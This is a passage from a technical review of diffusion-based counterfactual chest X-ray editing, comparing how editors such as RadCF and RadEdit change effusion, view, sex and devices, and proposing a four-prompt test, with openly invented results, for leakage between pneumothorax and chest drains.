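| RadEdit's generator with the team's structured inputs | 68.2% | 100% | 97.6% | 5.3 years |

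The text-only editor was the best at changing the effusion but by far the worst at preserving everything else. It switched the apparent view in a quarter of the scans and the apparent sex in almost a third. It also shifted the apparent age by more than can be explained by the error of the model that estimates age, which is only about 5 years on real scans.

An editor that redraws the whole chest can add more of the signs an effusion classifier detects, but it can also alter more of the image that should stay the same. A mask limits these unwanted changes. However, a large effusion can push the heart aside or hide the diaphragm, and the editor can't draw those signs if the mask is too small.

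The first column therefore gives a misleading ranking. At most 68% of the text-only edits can have the right effusion, view and sex together, and the share would be about 39% if the three kinds of error were independent. With the team's structured inputs, at least 66% of edits get all three right. Xing and colleagues don't report this combined rate, although it matters most to someone who wants to change only the effusion.

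Comparing SDXL with the other three editors doesn't isolate the effect of text, because SDXL is a different generator. The other three share a generator, so they are easier to compare with each other. Among them, the team's structured inputs changed the effusion 11.6 percentage points more often than the text and mask did, and preserved the view and sex about equally well. But the version with structured inputs also had extra training on labelled scans, which may explain part of the improvement.

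Its perfect score for keeping the view is weak evidence, because an editor that often fails to change the view on request is also less likely to change it by accident. The same editor changed the view only 60.0% of the time when prompted to, and the sex only 54.7% of the time. RadCF itself provides better evidence. It changed the view in 99.6% of cases when prompted to, and kept it in 99.7% of cases when prompted to change the effusion. The effusion edits succeeded 65.9% of the time.

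Composition is also a poor measure of unwanted changes. On a scale where 0 means that two images look identical, SDXL had the best composition of the four editors, at 0.015, and the worst reversibility, at 0.488. It could reproduce a scan almost perfectly when there was nothing to change, but it couldn't recover the original scan when an edit was reversed. Reversibility was 0.107 for RadEdit with a mask and 0.174 for the version with the team's structured inputs.

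#### How the team checked the judges

Effusion classifiers can learn to rely on view position, so Xing and colleagues trained separate classifiers for AP and PA scans and sent each edited scan to the one that matched its apparent view. On real NIH-14 scans, these classifiers had an AUC-ROC of 0.81 for AP and 0.86 for PA. The classifiers for view and sex scored 1.00 and 0.995, so the figures for how well the editors preserved view and sex are more reliable than the figures for how often they changed the effusion.

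The team then rescored edits from seven models and variants with six publicly available judges. The judges' rankings of the models were almost the same, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.95, but their success rates varied much more. For RadCF, the rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, well below the 65.9% from the team's own classifiers, although the two calculations may differ in other ways.

This check did not include SDXL, RadEdit or the structured-input versions of RadEdit, so their ranking on effusion still depends on the team's own classifiers. For view, sex and age, the team had only one alternative to its own classifiers.

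The measured success rate of one older model depends on the choice of judge. Its developers' recipe includes extra training to satisfy a set of classifiers. After this training, the model changed the effusion in 99.1% of cases according to the team's judge, but in between 63% and 77% according to the public judges. The same edits kept the patient's sex only 77.1% of the time and shifted the apparent age by almost 15 years.

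#### Devices as a fifth input

The RadCF experiment closest to a test with drains used BRAX, a Brazilian collection in which scans also have a label for support devices. Xing and colleagues added devices as a fifth input and changed them successfully in 72.9% of cases. When they changed the effusion instead, the device status stayed the same in 78.6% of cases.

Device status also changed often when the edit was to the patient's age or sex, staying the same in only 77.6% of cases for age and 73.2% for sex. Most of the apparent loss probably comes from errors by the judge, which had an AUC-ROC of only 0.74 on the PA scans that make up 70% of the collection. These results therefore show no sign that effusion edits affect devices more than other edits do. However, the label covers every kind of device, so it can miss a change to one device while others stay, as in the example of the disappearing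 pacemaker.

#### A simulated link between view and effusion

Xing and colleagues also used RadCF to test classifiers for shortcuts. They built ten training sets, each with a stronger link between view and effusion than the one before. In the set with the strongest link, 81.0% of PA scans showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of AP scans. This reverses the usual pattern in hospitals, where sicker patients tend to have AP scans.

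They trained a classifier at each setting and used RadCF to switch the view of the test scans. The share of effusion predictions that changed with the view rose from 11% to 47%, while the AUC-ROC on real scans stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Simple edits such as flipping the image or changing its brightness did not produce the same rise.

RadCF's view edits are too imprecise for any one of these percentages to be taken literally. In the main test, the effusion judgement stayed the same after only 72.6% of view edits, compared with 80.7% of sex edits. But the same generator edited the scans for all ten settings, so its errors can't easily explain why the rate rose with the bias.

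In a second experiment, the team added view-switched scans to the classifier's training data. At the strongest setting, this reduced the share of predictions that changed with the view from 59.3% to 11.5%. They made the test scans with a different version of the generator, because otherwise the classifier could have passed by learning patterns specific to the version that made the training scans. These results show that the edits are useful for finding and reducing a known shortcut in a classifier, but not whether the generator has shortcuts of its own.

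#### Unobserved confounders

The three-step procedure assumes that nothing outside the list of attributes affects both the attributes and the image. Severity of illness can violate this assumption, for example by making both an effusion and monitoring wires more likely, and RadCF's inputs on NIH-14 include neither severity nor wires. If wires are more common in training scans with an effusion, the model can learn to add them when the input indicates an effusion, just as a text-prompted model can when the prompt includes the word "effusion".

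Structured inputs therefore help with the features they include. A model that receives the view as a separate input doesn't need to infer it from the effusion input. The problem remains for features that aren't included. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can't be tested with images and labels alone. If it is false, an edit shows what the fitted model implies about the patient, which may differ from what would really have happened.

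They did test a related requirement, that the recovered noise should contain no information about the attributes. A simple probe on the noise from one version of the model could still identify the original view with an AUC-ROC of 0.967, where 0.5 would mean no information, though the result for effusion was much lower, at 0.571. The separation between noise and attributes is clearly incomplete, but information in the noise need not affect the new image, and RadCF could switch the view almost every time.

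Evaluators also have to decide which attributes should stay the same. If an effusion makes a patient too ill to stand, adding one should arguably change the view as well. Xing and colleagues tried this with a causal model in which effusion affects view. In the 307 scans where that model implied a new view, RadCF changed the effusion 82.7% of the time, whether or not it also changed the view. Only the edits that kept the view fixed correspond to the controlled direct effect.

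### Fixing the model or confining its output

An edit can change only the requested finding because the generator has learned to separate that finding from the features that usually appear with it, or because the software copies the rest of the original scan. The difference matters for synthetic training data because a scan generated from scratch has no original to copy.

Afaq and Raza's editor generates the requested edit alongside a plain reconstruction of the original scan. At each step, a learned gate sets how much of each to use at each position, and a final mask then copies back parts of the original. This final copying reduced the share of edits with an unrequested change from 4.1% to 0.8%. RadEdit's rate on the same requests was 7.0%.

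The gate also reduced unwanted changes before any copying. In areas that should have stayed the same, the average pixel error was 0.0190 with the gate and 0.0340 without it. After copying, the errors were 0.0075 and 0.0084, so most of the difference doesn't show in the finished images. But even the gate mixes in a reconstruction of the original scan, so it can't help when there isn't one.

Devices stayed in place in 476 of 480 edits. The choice of training data may have contributed as much to this as the gate did. Afaq and Raza trained on pairs of scans from the same patient in which the requested finding had changed, and excluded pairs with a newly recorded change in devices. The training data therefore included many examples of a finding changing while the devices stayed the same.

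*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* provides more evidence that training on such pairs changes the model itself. Its editor was trained on pairs of PA scans of the same patient and instructions such as adding or removing a finding. The table compares the editor with and without its region mask. "Race" is the AUC-ROC of a classifier that predicts the patient's recorded race from the edited scan, and "age" is the correlation between predicted and real age.

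| Editor | Disease AUC-ROC | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadEdit, given the same masks | 82.8% | 80.3% | 0.48 |
| New editor without its mask | 83.5% | 96.2% | 0.82 |
| New editor with its mask | 83.3% | 97.7% | 0.83 |

Almost all of the improvement over RadEdit remains without the mask. However, two scans of the same person always match in race and almost match in age, so the training pairs teach the model to preserve these attributes. They don't teach it to leave drains unchanged. A patient who develops a pneumothorax between two scans may also have received a drain, and a model trained on such pairs can learn to add both, so it matters that Afaq and Raza excluded pairs with device changes.

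*Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (Xia, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) also changes the model rather than its output. It trains the generator to give a lung, heart or arterial plaque the size the user requests, using a segmentor (a network that outlines structures) to measure the edited structure. After training, the user needs no mask or segmentor.

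Their results on CT scans of heart arteries also show that a poorly chosen training signal can make leakage worse. The researchers changed the amount of soft plaque and measured the error in the area of the artery's open channel, which should have stayed the same. The error was 5.75 mm² before the extra training, 12.59 mm² after training with a network that predicts only a number, and 6.32 mm² after training with a segmentor. The predicted number can be right even when the wrong part of the image has changed, whereas a segmentor's outline also has to be in the right place.

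*Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses organ masks to restrict the model's attention while it generates the edit. The model isn't retrained, so the masks constrain its edits without correcting what it learned. The gains over earlier editors are small, with a similarity between original and edited scans of 0.870, compared with 0.868 for the best earlier method. The paper doesn't separately measure whether devices or other findings changed.

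#### Guidance that applies to one attribute at a time

Some leakage comes from classifier-free guidance, because a single weight exaggerates everything in the request. If the inputs describe a woman with an effusion, a high weight exaggerates the signs of both, even when the user wanted to change only the effusion. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, give the changed attributes one weight and the unchanged ones another:

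$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{uncond}}+w_{\text{changed}}(\varepsilon_{\text{changed}}-\varepsilon_{\text{uncond}})+w_{\text{fixed}}(\varepsilon_{\text{fixed}}-\varepsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{changed}}$ is the model's noise prediction given only the attributes that should change, and $\varepsilon_{\text{fixed}}$ is its prediction given only the others.

The researchers tested this on MIMIC-CXR with inputs for sex, race and effusion. They measured how much guidance raised a classifier's AUC-ROC for each attribute, compared with a guidance weight of 1. When they changed the patient's sex with ordinary guidance, the AUC-ROC for attributes that should have stayed the same rose by 10.7 points, so the edits had exaggerated those attributes too. With separate weights, the rise was 0.6 points.

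This requires structured inputs and a decision about which attributes belong together, but no retraining. It wouldn't stop a drain from appearing if the model had learned to draw drains in response to the pneumothorax input.

### A test with four prompts

Researchers can test whether a text-conditioned generator links drains to pneumothorax without having to edit a real scan. They write four prompts, one for each combination of pneumothorax and drain (both, either alone, or neither), and run each prompt with the same 200 random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the starting noise, so the four images from each seed differ only because of the prompt. Radiologists who don't know the prompts then record whether each of the 800 images shows a pneumothorax and, separately, whether it shows a drain.

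The results in this table are invented:

| Prompt | Images with a pneumothorax | Images with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| "No pneumothorax. No chest drain." | 2% | 1% |
| "Pneumothorax. No chest drain." | 30% | 45% |
| "No pneumothorax. Chest drain in place." | 25% | 90% |
| "Pneumothorax. Chest drain in place." | 65% | 95% |

The first two rows show the effect of asking for a pneumothorax when the prompt rules out a drain. Pneumothorax rises from 2% to 30%, an effect of 28 percentage points. Drains rise from 1% to 45%, a leakage of 44 points. This generator therefore responds to the word "pneumothorax" by adding a drain more often than a pneumothorax.

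With $n$ images per prompt and rates $p_1$ and $p_0$, the approximate 95% margin of error for a difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

For the leakage, $p_1=0.45$, $p_0=0.01$ and $n=200$, so the margin is about 7 points and the true leakage is probably between 37 and 51 points. This formula treats the images as independent. Using the same seeds can reduce the margin, but it makes little difference here because almost none of the images for the first prompt have a drain.

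The first and third rows show how adding a drain to the prompt affects the rate of pneumothorax. Even when the prompt rules out pneumothorax, adding a drain raises the rate from 2% to 25%. When the prompt asks for pneumothorax, the rate rises from 30% to 65% with the drain added.

Leakage is harder to see when the prompt already asks for a drain. In the last two rows, asking for a pneumothorax raises the drain rate only from 90% to 95%, because almost every image has a drain anyway. A researcher who tested only prompts with drains would conclude that there was hardly any leakage.

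Each of the three views on what generators learn predicts a different pattern, if taken in its strict form:

| Effect | Invented result | The model draws confounders instead of the disease | The text controls each finding separately | The model learns the disease and its companions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax term on pneumothorax, drain ruled out | 28 points | Near zero | Large | Large |
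| Pneumothorax term on drains, drain ruled out | 44 points | Large | Near zero | Clearly above zero |
| Drain term on pneumothorax, pneumothorax ruled out | 23 points | Near zero | Near zero | Clearly above zero |

The invented results fit the third view best. The 28-point effect counts against a complete lack of understanding, and the other two effects count against separate control. Real results could easily be mixed. A generator might separate effusions from drains but fail to separate pneumothoraces from drains. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the test for each finding.

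The overall rates also don't show how often the two features appear together in the same image. For the prompt "Pneumothorax. No chest drain.", a correct image has a collapsed lung and no drain. With 30% of images showing a pneumothorax and 45% showing a drain, between 0% and 30% of images could be correct. Radiologists' answers for each image would give the exact figure.

An unreliable classifier could produce much of this pattern by itself. Suppose it wrongly labels 18% of images that have a drain but no pneumothorax as pneumothorax, as the better classifier in the *RadEdit* test did. If 90% of the images for the third prompt have a drain and none has a pneumothorax, the classifier would still label about 16% of them as pneumothorax, which would account for most of the 23-point effect.

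Repeating the test at a guidance weight of 1 would show how much of the leakage comes from the sampling method. Testing several wordings of each prompt would show how much the result depends on the wording, which can't be learned from 200 seeds with one wording.

### Negation and prompts that omit the drain

Three of the four prompts contain the word "no", and generators can mishandle negation for reasons unrelated to confounding. In the test by Schuit and colleagues, RoentGen followed "No" almost perfectly for effusion but hardly at all for atelectasis. If the prompt "Pneumothorax. No chest drain." produces an image with a drain, the cause could therefore be the word "pneumothorax", or the words "chest drain" if the model ignores the "no".

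The first prompt in the invented example names both features only to rule them out, and almost none of its images show either. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the model can apply "no" to the drain while drawing a pneumothorax. The model may simply have learned that two negative statements in a row describe a normal chest.

Also running the prompt "Pneumothorax.", with no mention of a drain, helps separate these explanations. If it produces drains in 60% of images, adding "No chest drain" reduces the rate to 45%, so the model follows those words to some extent. If it produces drains in only 30%, adding those words raises the rate to 45%, and negation is a large part of the problem. Researchers can also replace "No pneumothorax" with a positive description, such as "Both lungs fully expanded", and see whether the results change.

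For prompts that don't mention a drain, the correct drain rate is the rate in real scans whose reports use the same words, not zero. In the German scans that Rueckel and colleagues examined, drains were about 62 percentage points more common with a pneumothorax on one side than without a pneumothorax. A generator trained on those scans, with reports that never mentioned drains, should show the same difference between the prompts "Pneumothorax." and "No pneumothorax." If the difference were 44 points, the generator would be understating the link between pneumothorax and drains.
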